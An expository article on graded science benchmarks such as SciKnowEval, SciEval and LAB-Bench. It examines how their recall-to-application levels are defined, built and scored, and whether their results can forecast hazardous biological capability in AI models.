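# Graded benchmarks of scientific competence as forecasts of hazardous AI capability

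## What graded science benchmarks are and why they are read as warnings

A graded science benchmark is a set of science questions or tasks that its makers have sorted into levels of ability, usually some version of recall, comprehension, reasoning and application. Researchers give the same items to many AI models, score every model by the same rule and publish the results. Most of the models are large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and answer in text. *SciKnowEval* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2024), for example, spreads about 70,000 questions over five levels, from memory to application.

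Scientists use such scores to judge how much a model could help them, but other readers look to them for signs of danger. A model that has moved from recalling facts to applying them may be close to the expertise a person would need to do serious harm, so its developer should prepare. Most of the published evidence concerns biology, where the fear is that a model could help someone make a weapon.

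### Basic terms

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, scored by the same rule for every model. A benchmark on garden birds, for example, might have 200 photographs with one accepted name for each. The score is usually the share of items the model gets right, so a model that names 150 of the 200 birds correctly scores 75%.

A question's level is the kind of thinking its author meant it to require, which is separate from its difficulty. Naming a rare warbler from a blurred photograph takes only recall, yet most people would fail. Most people would manage to choose a spot for a bird feeder in a garden with a cat, even though that takes application.

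An expert baseline is the score of human specialists on the same questions under stated conditions. Five ornithologists with an hour and no field guide might average 88% on the bird quiz, and their score would change if they had the guide. Expert baselines can be far below 100%. In the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which presents two years of testing by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, people with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38% on a set of open-ended biology questions and 48% on a chemistry set. Models first passed the biology baseline in early 2024. By 2025 the best models scored about 60% above it, which works out at roughly 61% of the available marks, so they were well ahead of the experts but still got much of the test wrong.

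A benchmark is saturated when the leading models all score so high that it no longer separates them. If the five newest models all name between 97% and 99% of the birds in a quiz, their scores cannot show which of them is best.

Uplift is how much better a person does a task with an AI model than without it. If beginners can name 80 birds unaided and 140 with a model's help, the uplift is 60 birds. Economists measure much the same thing in ordinary work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the usual productivity gain from AI at 20–60% in controlled studies and 15–30% in most experiments in real workplaces. A benchmark tests the model alone, whereas an uplift study tests people, and its result depends on what the comparison group may use. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), adopts a definition that compares the model with tools people already have, such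 as internet search.

### Why developers and governments want early notice

A developer can strengthen a model's safeguards or delay its release, but only if it learns of a dangerous ability in time. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, says its members' capability assessments aim to determine whether a model has abilities that could increase risks to public safety, for instance by making chemical or biological weapons easier to develop. McCaslin and colleagues, who propose a standard for reporting such tests, say outsiders could use the lead time to put safeguards in place, speed up work on defensive technologies and help the rest of society adapt. They think early warning matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download, because a developer often cannot take back such a release.

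Governments have their own interest in these benchmarks because the same abilities can be used for good or harm. A model that can explain why an experiment failed is useful to a doctoral student and could also help someone with harmful intentions. The UK AI Security Institute concludes that some of the barriers that limited risky research to trained specialists are eroding. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written by a group of Chinese and international experts, recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, with thresholds set in advance, wherever the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse. The group also assessed 24 countries and found most of them better prepared in their institutions than in technical evaluation.

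Getting early warning means testing every important new model, which favours tests that are cheap and easy to repeat. *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, estimates that a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop, while an uplift study with enough participants to give a reliable answer costs millions. Running a finished benchmark on another model costs a fraction of what it cost to build, though the cost can still be significant when the model reasons at length before answering.

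Large human trials are also slow. SecureBio thinks researchers might manage one a year, but not one for every model release or even every model generation. A new generation may arrive two months after a trial ends, so that the results describe models people are already moving away from. SecureBio compares benchmarks to test-tube studies in drug development, which fall between reasoning from theory and a full clinical trial. It hopes that a few good trials could eventually anchor a much larger and cheaper programme of benchmark testing.

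Benchmarks also produce scores that anyone can compare across companies and years. SecureBio's dashboard (2026) covers nine companies, more than three years and over a dozen measures, with every test run under identical settings. Ho and Berg (2025) write in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, that no other kind of test makes such comparisons as easy.

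### From measures of usefulness to warnings

Most general science benchmarks began as measures of usefulness. For example, the research organisation FutureHouse released LAB-Bench in 2024 to find out whether a model could do practical biological research. Its more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions are sorted by research task (reading the literature, interpreting figures, searching databases, finding errors in laboratory protocols) rather than by level. Its successor, *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), has more than 1,900 tasks and the same purpose. It is meant to measure whether AI systems can do meaningful scientific work, and to help people build better tools for it. Feng and colleagues likewise hoped that their five levels would promote stronger scientific models.

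Later, mostly other people began to read such scores as warnings. The Frontier Model Forum made general scientific knowledge and general scientific reasoning two of the four domains in its taxonomy of biological safety tests, and put LAB-Bench on its list of publicly disclosed safety evaluations. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy that uses accuracy on open biology benchmarks, including LAB-Bench, as a preliminary check for biological threats, followed by closer examination. Concordia AI, which runs a public risk monitor covering 15 developers, also reports LAB-Bench results under biological capabilities. Its summary, *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, says that two models had outscored the experts on questions about planning cloning experiments, and that the best model scored 71.5 against the experts' 79 on questions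 about DNA and protein sequences.

The practice is common among the largest developers too. In June 2025, Ho and Berg reviewed the published biological risk tests of eight AI companies and found that benchmarks made up around 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Parts of LAB-Bench were among the three public benchmarks the companies used most, although Ho and Berg note that it was not designed to measure risky abilities. Developers sometimes acknowledge the limits of such tests. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which assesses a coding model under Meta's safety framework, combined public and private tests but cautioned that together they covered only knowledge and experimental design, not every ability that might help someone in practice.

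There is a reasonable case for borrowing these benchmarks, since much of the skill used in legitimate biology would also be useful for misusing it, and the questions already exist, often with expert baselines. But people who write questions to find a good research assistant have no particular reason to choose questions that distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one. Other researchers have since built benchmarks that directly test hazardous knowledge, which answers part of this objection.

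### Two kinds of forecast

Benchmark scores can be used to make two forecasts. The first is when models will reach a given score. A forecaster can make it using only past scores and release dates, and check it by waiting. The second is how much danger that score implies. This requires knowledge of people, laboratories and materials as well as models, and waiting is a poor way to check it because the harmful event is rare and people are trying to prevent it.

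A river gauge presents the same problem. Hydrologists may predict very accurately the day the water will reach three metres, but whether that floods the town depends on the height of the embankment, which the gauge does not measure.

The UK AI Security Institute publishes rising trend lines but warns that its report "should not be read as a forecast", because its tests do not capture everything that determines an ability's real-world effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly cautions that benchmarks of real work tasks may not reliably predict what AI will do to jobs and wages. For biology, the fullest statement is the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026), the founding document of a group of testers from China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. It states that no existing kind of evaluation directly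 measures biological risk. To infer a change in risk, an analyst has to specify the attacker, where the model is available and the path to harm, and then show that the measured ability removes or weakens an obstacle on that path, or makes the harm worse. Turner's (2026) review of the field, *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, focuses mainly on the gap between test results and an estimate of real risk.

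### The argument in six premises

Suppose a model's score on the application questions of a biology benchmark has risen from 40% to 65% in a year, and biologists with doctorates score 70%. A reader concludes that within months a beginner will be able to get dangerous expert help from such a model. That conclusion rests on six premises.

1. The levels are separate abilities in a fixed order. Unless they are, a high score in application adds little to a high score in recall, and success at one level gives no notice of the next. If a single general ability lifts every level at once, one overall score would do as well as the grading.

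2. The abilities that the benchmark tests are ones that a dangerous project needs. NTI notes that higher scores on knowledge benchmarks may be weak evidence of added risk if materials, hands-on expertise or laboratory capacity are still what holds an attacker back. Skill at working out why an experiment failed could count for more, provided it lets someone complete a step that they could not otherwise complete.

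3. The score reflects what the model can do. Scores can mislead in both directions: they come out too high if the answers were in the model's training data, and too low if the testers gave the model poor instructions or the wrong tools. Even the choice between a "high" and a "max" setting for reasoning effort can change a result, and NTI observes that testers do not always report which one they used.

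4. The model's ability passes to the person using it. That person has to ask a sensible question, recognise a good answer and then carry it out by hand, and only trials with human participants test this directly.

5. The point of danger can be fixed in advance. A developer that promises stronger safeguards at some capability threshold has to know which results would show that a model has reached it. SecureBio suspects that for biology this may be impossible. Its comparison is with software, where coding agents took off very quickly once they were good enough for many real tasks, although benchmark scores tend to rise predictably.

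6. Progress is regular enough to date. A forecaster has to extend a line of scores into the future, and saturation keeps cutting the line short. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative, though a harder group still separates the models. Replacing a worn-out benchmark creates a break of its own: when Laurent and colleagues moved from LAB-Bench to its successor, accuracy fell by between 26% and 46%, depending on the model, with no change in the models themselves.

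The first five premises link a score to a danger, and the sixth gives the danger a date. The reader's conclusion needs all six, so moderate doubts about each add up quickly. If each premise independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all six were true would be about 26%. This figure is only an illustration, because the real premises overlap and can be partly true.

A false premise can make the warning too early or too late. It comes too early if beginners cannot use a model's answers, but too late if testers failed to elicit the model's best work or if a dangerous project requires less than the benchmark does.

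## What recall, comprehension, reasoning and application mean in a benchmark

Judging whether models have moved from recalling science to applying it requires knowing what benchmark makers mean by those words. Their definitions differ, although most of their schemes go back to a classification of learning goals and test questions that a group of American examiners published in 1956.

### Bloom's taxonomy

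Benjamin Bloom, who helped run examinations at the University of Chicago, hoped to save work by having universities share test questions. To do that, they needed a common way to describe what a question tested. A group of measurement specialists met about twice a year from 1949 to devise one, and their *Taxonomy of Educational Objectives* came out in 1956. Krathwohl, who co-wrote both the original and its 2001 revision, gives this history in *A Revision of Bloom's Taxonomy* (2002).

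Bloom's original taxonomy has six categories: knowledge, comprehension, application, analysis, synthesis and evaluation. Bloom's group arranged them from simple to complex and assumed that a student had to master each one before the next. Educators often used the categories to see what a course or an exam covered, and almost always found a heavy emphasis on recall. *MicroVQA* (2025), which introduces a microscopy benchmark, reports that existing AI benchmarks in science and biomedicine also mostly test recall and comprehension.

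In the 2001 revision the categories became verbs, and creating (formerly synthesis) moved to the top:

- Remember: retrieve knowledge from long-term memory.
- Understand: work out the meaning of something written, spoken or drawn.
- Apply: use a procedure in a given situation.
- Analyse: break material into parts and see how they fit together.
- Evaluate: judge something against criteria or standards.
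- Create: combine elements into a new whole.

The revisers also separated what a student does from the kind of knowledge involved, which may be factual, conceptual, procedural (how to do something) or metacognitive (about thinking itself). A student can therefore remember a term or a method. Graded AI benchmarks tend to keep verbs such as "remember" but drop the kind of knowledge, so a single recall score can cover both the name of the yeast in bread and the steps for kneading dough. This makes the score less useful for forecasting danger, because a remembered method may help a person far more than a remembered name.

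The revision also loosened the order of the categories. Explaining an idea, which belongs to understanding, can be more complex than carrying out a routine procedure, which belongs to applying. Krathwohl still expected the midpoint of each category to be more complex than the midpoint of the one before it.

### The four levels defined

Most graded science benchmarks use some version of four levels. A single topic, why bread rises, is enough to illustrate them all.

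Recall means producing or recognising a fact in much the same form as it was learned. An example is the question "Which gas makes dough rise?" Someone who has never come across the answer, carbon dioxide, cannot work it out by reasoning.

Comprehension means understanding a fact or passage well enough to restate, summarise, compare or explain it. For example, a model might explain that kneaded dough holds gas better than barely mixed dough because kneading develops the gluten into a stretchy network that traps the bubbles. Some questions supply the material, such as a paragraph about fermentation followed by a statement to mark true or false.

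Reasoning means reaching a conclusion that is not contained in the question or in any single remembered fact. For example, a question might describe two bowls of the same dough left for an hour, one in a fridge and one beside a warm oven, and ask which has risen more. To answer, a model has to combine the fact that yeast produces the gas that makes dough rise with the fact that yeast works faster in the warm. Calculation usually counts as reasoning too, such as working out how much yeast a recipe needs when the flour is increased from 500 grams to 800.

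Application means using knowledge to give an answer that someone could act on in a particular practical situation. Suppose a bakery's loaves have been flat since Monday, when the owner changed flour supplier and the heating broke down, and the baker asks what to check first. Either change could be the cause, so a good answer would propose a way to tell them apart, perhaps by making one batch with the old flour in the same cold room.

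Even at the application level, the model only produces text. *IndustrialKnowEval* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of industrial knowledge, defines its top level as applying knowledge to engineering problems described in text. Bloom's taxonomy has a similar gap. Krathwohl notes that the original group never published a taxonomy of physical skills, although others later did. A model could get full marks for application without showing that its advice would help someone with poor manual skills.

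### The same words in different schemes

*SciEval* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2024) stays close to Bloom but reduces the six categories to four dimensions: basic knowledge, knowledge application, scientific calculation and research ability. Research ability covers framing a problem, designing an experiment, analysing data and summing up. *SciAssess* (Cai, Cai and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models analyse scientific literature at three levels: memorisation, comprehension, and analysis and reasoning.

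Feng and colleagues took SciKnowEval's five levels from the "Doctrine of the Mean", a Confucian text that describes learning as studying extensively, enquiring earnestly, thinking profoundly, discerning clearly and practising assiduously. They translate these into memory, comprehension, reasoning, discernment and application. They preferred this scheme to Bloom's because they wanted to encourage models to act responsibly as well as to know things. Wang and colleagues start from Bloom's scheme and arrive at almost the same list, but without discernment: memory, comprehension, reasoning and engineering application.

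The table sorts five baking tasks by the published definitions. Some of the placements are debatable, because the definitions overlap.

| Task | Bloom, 2001 revision | SciEval | SciAssess | SciKnowEval | IndustrialKnowEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the gas that makes dough rise | Remember | Basic knowledge | Memorisation | Memory | Memory |
| Explain why kneading helps dough hold gas | Understand | Basic knowledge or knowledge application | Comprehension | Comprehension | Comprehension |
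| Adjust the yeast for 800 grams of flour | Apply | Scientific calculation | Analysis and reasoning | Reasoning | Reasoning |
| Find out why this week's loaves are flat | Analyse | Knowledge application | Analysis and reasoning | Reasoning or application | Engineering application |
| Plan an experiment to compare three flours | Create | Research ability | None | Application | Engineering application |

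The schemes agree about recall and disagree most about application. In the revised Bloom's taxonomy, applying means using a procedure and ranks below analysing. In SciKnowEval, application is the top level, and its biology tasks include drafting experimental protocols and designing proteins, which the revised taxonomy would class as creating. A claim that models have mastered application could therefore mean that they can follow an existing procedure or that they can devise a new one. Only the second would suggest that a model can help where no procedure exists.

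"Understanding" is just as ambiguous. Bloom's group considered the word but dropped it, because teachers who want students to "really" understand may mean anything from comprehension to synthesis. *SciHorizon* (2025), another benchmark of scientific ability, describes understanding as going beyond factual memorisation, but it takes its life-science questions for this category from existing medical question sets. One of those sets, MedMCQA, also supplied some of the calculation questions that Feng and colleagues count as reasoning.

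Benchmarks sometimes place the same questions at opposite ends of a scale. Sun and colleagues took 1,000 questions from PubMedQA, in which a model reads the abstract of a biomedical paper and answers yes, no or maybe. They almost certainly classed these as tests of research ability, because their fixed question set contains exactly 1,000 research-ability questions, all in biology. Feng and colleagues put 947 PubMedQA questions under comprehension, and GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's 2024 models, got 95% of them right. That score would look like near-perfect research ability under Sun and colleagues' scheme, but under Feng and colleagues' scheme it shows that the model can read an abstract.

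Researchers also disagree about which abilities a whole benchmark tests. MMLU is a large, widely used set of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. Sun and colleagues say it tests knowledge, application and calculation, Feng and colleagues say it tests memory and reasoning, and Wang and colleagues say it tests only memory. Feng and colleagues also say LAB-Bench tests memory, comprehension and reasoning but not application, even though its makers built it to measure practical research skills. Anyone comparing application scores from two benchmarks should look at the tasks first.

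### Level, difficulty, school grade and breadth

Wang and colleagues explicitly avoid treating the higher levels of their benchmark as harder, because they argue that an item's difficulty for a model depends on the specific knowledge it tests. Their results support this. In the full benchmark, memory and comprehension questions have one correct option, reasoning questions can have several, and application questions need a written answer. Because these differences make raw scores hard to compare across the four levels, the team also put a sample from every level into the same single-answer format. In that format, twelve models averaged 74% on memory, 81% on comprehension and 70% on reasoning. They averaged 54% on memory questions that asked for specific values from a source, which was lower than on any type of comprehension or reasoning question.

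The order of difficulty also depended on how the answers were marked. In a second sample, ten models had to write their answers, and graders gave credit only for answers that covered every key point. All ten then scored higher on memory than on comprehension. Scores were still lower on reasoning than on comprehension, so level and difficulty are somewhat related. But a question's level is a poor predictor of how many models will get it wrong.

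For models and people alike, recalling an obscure fact can be harder than doing a simple calculation. In the biology part of SciKnowEval, Feng and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored 34% on identifying the properties of proteins, which they class as memory, but 58% on a small set of calculations and 99% on detailed understanding of textbook passages. A low recall score therefore does not rule out strong performance at the levels above recall. Poor recall may also be the easiest weakness to fix, since a person or a model with a search engine can look up a missing fact.

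The school grade of a question is separate from the kind of thinking it requires. A seven-year-old can create something, such as a test of whether sugar makes dough rise faster, and a professor who names an enzyme is recalling it. *Computing in the Life Sciences* (2024), a review, matches remembering and understanding to study before college, applying and analysing to college, and evaluating and creating to the years after it. This may reflect what schools and universities emphasise, but it does not describe the kinds of thinking themselves. Feng and colleagues separate grade from kind of thinking when they compare benchmarks. They list ScienceQA, which draws on elementary and high school lessons, as testing both memory and reasoning, and they record college-level material in a different column.

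Benchmark results can mislead when recall and application questions differ in how advanced their subject matter is. If the recall questions come from school textbooks and the application questions from doctoral research, a model may do worse on application only because the material is more advanced. If a newer model then does equally well on both, a reader might conclude that it has learned to apply knowledge when it has mainly learned more specialised biology.

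Breadth is the number of subjects a model can handle, and it can vary at any level. A model might recall facts about many subjects but reason well about only one. Breadth is easy to confuse with memory because both SciKnowEval and IndustrialKnowEval define memory partly in terms of breadth. All 18 models that Wang and colleagues tested on the full IndustrialKnowEval benchmark did best on electric power and worst on metallurgy, with averages of 76% and 60%. Metallurgy had a larger share of the hard questions about specific values, but Wang and colleagues calculate that this explains only about 40% of its gap with the other fields. An average over many fields can hide a strength or weakness in the field a forecaster cares about.

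### When the model takes a different route

A level describes the thinking that a question's writer expected, but a model may reach the answer another way. The question about the two bowls of dough requires reasoning from someone who has never considered it. A model trained on hundreds of baking guides may instead recall that dough rises faster in the warm. Its correct answer is then evidence of recall, even though the benchmark counts it toward the reasoning score.

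Teachers can guard against answers from memory because they know what they have taught. Krathwohl describes a history teacher who asked her students to write a persuasive editorial and required at least one argument that the class had not covered. Benchmark makers rarely know in such detail what a model has read. *SciHorizon* had experts turn existing material into multiple-choice questions to test comprehension rather than simple recall, but a new format does little to prevent recall if the model remembers the original question and its answer.

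New questions are a better defence against memorisation. Sun and colleagues generated some physics questions from formulas so that models could not have seen them. GPT-4, the strongest model they tested, scored 65% on the fixed physics questions but only 26% on the new ones, which was close to guessing. Memorisation probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the two sets were not matched for difficulty. Still, the fixed score alone would have misrepresented how well GPT-4 could do physics.

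When a problem is common, such as loaves that come out flat, a remembered answer is as useful to the person asking as a reasoned one. The difference matters when the problem is new, as problems in laboratory troubleshooting often are. If a model scores well on reasoning questions because it memorised the answers, its score makes it look readier for new problems than it is.

The answer format can lower a question's level too. *MicroVQA* notes that multiple-choice questions can test five of Bloom's categories but not creating. Wang and colleagues converted some of their application questions into multiple choice, with one good answer and three plausible wrong ones. GPT-5 picked the right answer 99% of the time, and Alibaba's Qwen-Plus 97%. On the full set, where the models had to write their own answers, they earned 84% and 73% of the marks. The two sets of scores are not strictly comparable,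 because written answers could earn part marks and Qwen-Plus was itself the grader. But recognising the right repair among four options is easier than thinking of one, and people who ask a model for help will rarely have four options to give it.

### The problem with "discernment"

The fourth level of SciKnowEval, discernment, has no clear counterpart in the other schemes. Feng and colleagues define it as making correct, secure and ethical decisions based on scientific knowledge. Its three biology tasks require the model to refuse 297 harmful questions, answer 510 questions about whether proteins are toxic and pass a laboratory safety test of 192 questions.

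These tasks measure different things. Suppose a dog owner asks a model how to turn leftover raw dough into a dog treat. Raw dough can make a dog seriously ill, so a good answer depends on knowing about the danger and choosing to warn the owner. A model with no knowledge of dogs that refused every question about pets would also avoid doing harm, and it would score very well on a test that counted only refusals.

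Feng and colleagues class predicting whether a protein is soluble as reasoning, but predicting whether it is toxic as discernment. Both tasks seem to require much the same thinking. The difference is that toxicity is dangerous, so the level here describes the subject of the question rather than the kind of thinking it requires.

Combining the three tasks can hide large differences between models. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused all the harmful biology questions. GPT-4o often failed to refuse them, but it answered 86% of the toxicity questions and 87% of the safety test correctly. Their average ranks for discernment in biology were still close, at 5.0 and 5.7 among 26 models.

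One argument for testing knowledge and choice together is that a model cannot avoid a danger it does not recognise. When Feng and colleagues tried OpenAI's o1 models on some of the harder questions, they found that the models had learned safety rules but could still give harmful answers about unusual toxic compounds and viruses because they did not know enough about them. A developer who wants a safe assistant therefore has good reason to check whether a model follows safety rules but lacks the knowledge to apply them.

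A forecaster needs separate scores for predicting toxicity and refusing harmful requests, because an improvement in a model's discernment could mean that the danger has gone up or down. A model that predicts toxicity better can give more help to someone who wants to do harm, as well as to someone trying to prevent it. A model that refuses more harmful requests is less likely to help someone do harm, at least in the form its developer released.

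## How questions are collected, sorted into levels and scored

SciKnowEval is a good benchmark for tracing how questions are collected, sorted and scored, because Feng and colleagues published its prompts, task lists and marking instructions. The first of its two main versions, from 2024, has 70,203 questions in biology, chemistry, physics and materials science, with results for 26 models. The second, presented at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2025, has about 28,000 questions and results for 20 models. Both use the same five levels, but the shares and scores from the 2024 version may not hold for the 2025 one.

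### Where the questions come from

A language model wrote most of the questions in the 2024 version. Feng and colleagues gave GPT-4o passages from research papers and textbooks and told it to write questions about the knowledge in them, usually with four options. The questions had to challenge a human expert who could not see the passage, but the correct answer had to appear in the passage. Given a page on why salt slows yeast, for example, the model might describe a baker whose dough rises slowly and list too much salt as one of four possible causes. The published task lists add up to about 42,900 questions made from texts this way, or 61% of the total.

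Another 18% came from existing question sets, including MMLU, MedMCQA and SciEval. A model reworded these questions and reordered their options to make it harder for other models to answer from memory.

The remaining 21% came from scientific databases. Each entry pairs something, such as a protein sequence, with known facts about it, and a template turns the pair into a question. For example, a template could turn the robin's entry in a database of garden birds into "Which of these birds is about 14 cm long?" and do the same for every other species. Templates produce questions with little effort, but all the questions from one template test much the same thing.

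Much of the benchmark comes from the collection methods that took the least effort. Questions that GPT-4o wrote from research papers make up 79% of the recall level and 44% of the whole 2024 version. Biology papers alone supplied 14,862 questions, more than three times as many as the application level contains.

### How a question gets its level

Most questions get their level from their task. The 2024 version has 78 tasks, each with a fixed level that applies to all its questions. All the questions from biology papers therefore count as recall, although Feng and colleagues told GPT-4o to set its questions in specific scenarios, and some of these questions may take more than recall to answer. A language model sorted older questions that had no label matching the five levels.

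Sun and colleagues relied on a model more directly for SciEval. They took most of their fixed questions from a website where people answer each other's science questions. They used a single prompt to have GPT-4 shorten the correct answer, invent three wrong ones and label the question as basic knowledge, calculation or application. People then checked its output.

The way a question is made also limits the level it can reach. A reasoning question should require a conclusion that no single source states, but when GPT-4o wrote questions from passages in papers and textbooks, the answers had to appear in the passage. This may be why all 8,368 reasoning questions in SciKnowEval's 2024 version came from older question sets or databases instead.

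The databases largely determine what counts as "reasoning" in biology. Of the 1,292 biology reasoning questions, 1,232 require a prediction about proteins, such as how stable one is or whether two interact. A model's biology reasoning score therefore mainly measures how well it interprets protein data. The score is weak evidence about whether the model could work out why an experiment failed, which is probably closer to what someone forecasting hazardous capability wants to know.

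Other researchers select questions instead of labelling them. In *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, Li, Liu and colleagues argue that existing science benchmarks contain too many factual questions and overlook failures of reasoning. They reviewed existing benchmarks by hand and used ten datasets to build SciREAS, a new benchmark focused on reasoning.

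### Screening

Feng and colleagues worried most about the questions that a model had written, and screened them in three stages. First, GPT-4o looked for the answer to each question in its source passage, and the team deleted any question whose answer could not be confirmed. Next, two experts in biology and chemistry, with help from five graduate students, spent a week judging a random sample of about 5% and rejected 2.1% of it. Finally, a model summarised the faults in the rejected questions and searched the full dataset for similar ones. The team repeated the second and third stages twice, and by the end the experts were rejecting fewer than 0.2%.

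A 5% sample of the 42,900 generated questions would be about 2,100, so the first rejection rate corresponds to about 45 bad questions. Models alone checked the other 95%. The open-book stage confirmed that the passage contained the answer, but not that the passage was right. If a baking manual wrongly said that salt speeds up yeast, a question with that answer would pass.

The low rejection rate is reasonable evidence that the questions are clear and the answers sound, but not that the levels are right. Under the reviewers' six criteria, a question had to make sense without its source, be clear and test specialist knowledge, and its answer had to be complete, clear and accurate. No criterion covered whether the question required the kind of thinking its level names, so a well-written question at the wrong level could pass every stage.

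### Scoring

Multiple-choice and true-or-false questions are easy to score, because a program can compare the model's choice with the answer key. For some tasks with written answers, software measures how closely the answer matches a reference, for example by aligning a protein sequence the model designed with a known one. For others, GPT-4o scores the answer from 1 to 5.

GPT-4o marked about half of the application questions in the 2024 version, including those that require a model to plan an experiment. For the planning questions, Feng and colleagues had GPT-4o turn the abstract of a published laboratory method into a researcher's request, and used a summary of the method as the reference answer. GPT-4o then compared each model's plan with the reference and could count only the steps that appeared there as correct. A workable plan that used a different method could therefore lose marks.

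GPT-4o was also one of the 26 models tested. It ranked first at planning biology procedures, with an average of 3.13 out of 5 to 3.07 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A slight preference for its own style could explain a gap that small, but there is no clear sign of one. GPT-4o also marked the task of listing materials for an experiment, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored slightly higher than GPT-4o there.

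In SciEval, Sun and colleagues asked models open-ended questions about 12 basic university experiments and marked the answers themselves. GPT-4 scored 93%. The best models were good at explaining the principles of an experiment and designing it, but weaker at analysing the results. Feng and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that existing models could not write high-quality experimental protocols. The two results are compatible, since planning a standard teaching experiment is easier than reconstructing a method from a research journal. But either result alone would give the wrong idea of how well the models of the time could plan experiments.

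The model used to mark written answers can also change while the benchmark's name stays the same. Inspect Evals, a collection of AI tests hosted by the UK government, includes a copy of Feng and colleagues' SciKnowEval that uses the older version's task list, although the dataset has since been updated. By default, this copy marks written answers with GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o. Two SciKnowEval scores from different years may therefore differ because of the questions or the marker, and a forecaster should check both before treating the scores as a trend.

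### What the results showed in 2024

Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first overall in the 2024 version, followed by GPT-4o and Qwen2-72B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Feng and colleagues concluded that even the best models struggled with reasoning and application. They reached much the same conclusion in the 2025 version.

On recall questions from research papers, GPT-4o scored 84% in biology, 86% in chemistry, 88% in physics and 76% in materials science. It mostly scored above 94% on multiple-choice and true-or-false comprehension questions, but between 24% and 52% on the six protein tasks that count as reasoning in biology. On application tasks, only three of the 26 models averaged more than 3 out of 5 at planning biology procedures, and hardly any of the designed proteins resembled the reference.

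ChemDFM, a fairly small model with extra training in chemistry, ranked 14th overall but scored 0.85 out of 1 at generating molecules from descriptions, against 0.61 for GPT-4o. A specialised model can therefore outperform the overall leaders on one application task despite ranking below them overall.

Some low scores rose sharply when the testers added three worked examples to the prompt. GPT-4o went from 52% to 79% at predicting the fluorescence of proteins, and Claude 3 Sonnet from 52% to 80%. Meta's Llama 3 8B went from 0% to 79% at extracting chemical compositions from text. Three examples are unlikely to have taught it materials science, so it probably scored 0% at first because its answers were in the wrong format.

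Feng and colleagues also tested two of OpenAI's o1 models, which work through a problem at length before answering, on 1,775 questions that GPT-4o-mini had got wrong. The o1 models did much better at calculation and reasoning, but improved little in recall, comprehension or application. This suggests that one kind of progress can raise scores at some levels and leave others almost unchanged. The evidence is limited, because questions selected for one model's failures are not a fair sample of any level.

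### Level and format

The format of the questions changes along with the level, so the gap in the 2024 results between models' high scores on recall and their lower scores at the top levels may partly reflect format. The table shows the make-up of the 2024 version, with the last column worked out from its task lists.

| Level | Questions | Share of total | Multiple choice or true/false |
|---|---|---|---|
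| Memory (recall) | 39,264 | 55.93% | 95% |
| Comprehension | 12,896 | 18.37% | 61% |
| Reasoning | 8,368 | 11.92% | Over 90% |
| Discernment | 5,257 | 7.49% | Over 60% |
| Application | 4,418 | 6.29% | None |

Question format affects scores partly because guessing raises them on multiple-choice tests. A model that can answer half the questions on a four-option test and picks at random on the rest will score about 62.5%, but about 50% if it has to write its answers. A model that can't answer any of them will score about 25% on the multiple-choice version and about 0% on the written one. If recall is tested with multiple-choice questions and application with written answers, some of the gap between them would appear even if models were equally good at both.

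GPT-4o's results within a single level suggest that the effect could be large. It scored between 95% and 99% on the four biology comprehension tasks with fixed options, but between 17% and 38% on the three where it had to list the relationships described in a text, such as which drugs affect each other. Feng and colleagues found that it often lost marks for adding relationships that were not in the reference answer. The recall results were similarly split. GPT-4o got 84% of the questions from biology papers right, but when it had to write a description of a protein, the match with the reference text was only 0.12 out of 1.

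The tasks in these comparisons differ in more than format, so the comparisons do not isolate its effect. Listing every relationship in a passage is harder than spotting one correct statement about it, and a description can be accurate without using the reference's wording. Still, the comparisons show that models can score as poorly on a low-level written task as on many application tasks.

Level and format vary together in SciKnowEval, so the scores can't be used to separate their effects. The gap between recall and application is therefore a poor measure of how much models still need to improve. It could also close for reasons that have little to do with science, for instance if newer models became better at writing answers in the form the marker rewards.

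### Average ranks and pooled scores

Feng and colleagues rank the 26 models on each task and average the ranks, rather than combining the scores into one percentage, because the tasks use different scales. A lower average is better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's overall average was 3.71, GPT-4o's was 4.68 and Qwen2-72B's was 6.35. Every task counts equally, so the 60 biology calculation questions affect a model's overall rank as much as the 14,862 questions from biology papers.

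An average rank shows how a model compares with others, but not how well it performs the tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an average rank of 1.5 for biology application, yet it scored 3.07 and 2.56 out of 5 on the two planning tasks, and 0.07 and 0.02 on protein design and single-cell analysis. The best model at protein design, ChatGLM3-6B, scored just 0.17 out of 1. It is a small model that ranked 20th overall.

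Ranks can exaggerate small differences when most models do well. Most of the 26 models scored above 96% on detailed understanding of biology textbook passages, so that task was already close to saturation in 2024. GPT-4o, which scored 99.4%, ranked more than ten places above Qwen1.5-7B, which scored 97.6%. Ranks are also of little use for tracking progress over time, because an unchanged model falls in rank when better models are added.

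Pooling all the questions into a single percentage causes a different problem. Suppose a model scores 90% on recall, 80% on comprehension, 60% on reasoning, 60% on discernment and 20% on application. With the shares in the 2024 version, its pooled score is

0.5593 × 90 + 0.1837 × 80 + 0.1192 × 60 + 0.0749 × 60 + 0.0629 × 20 ≈ 77.9%.

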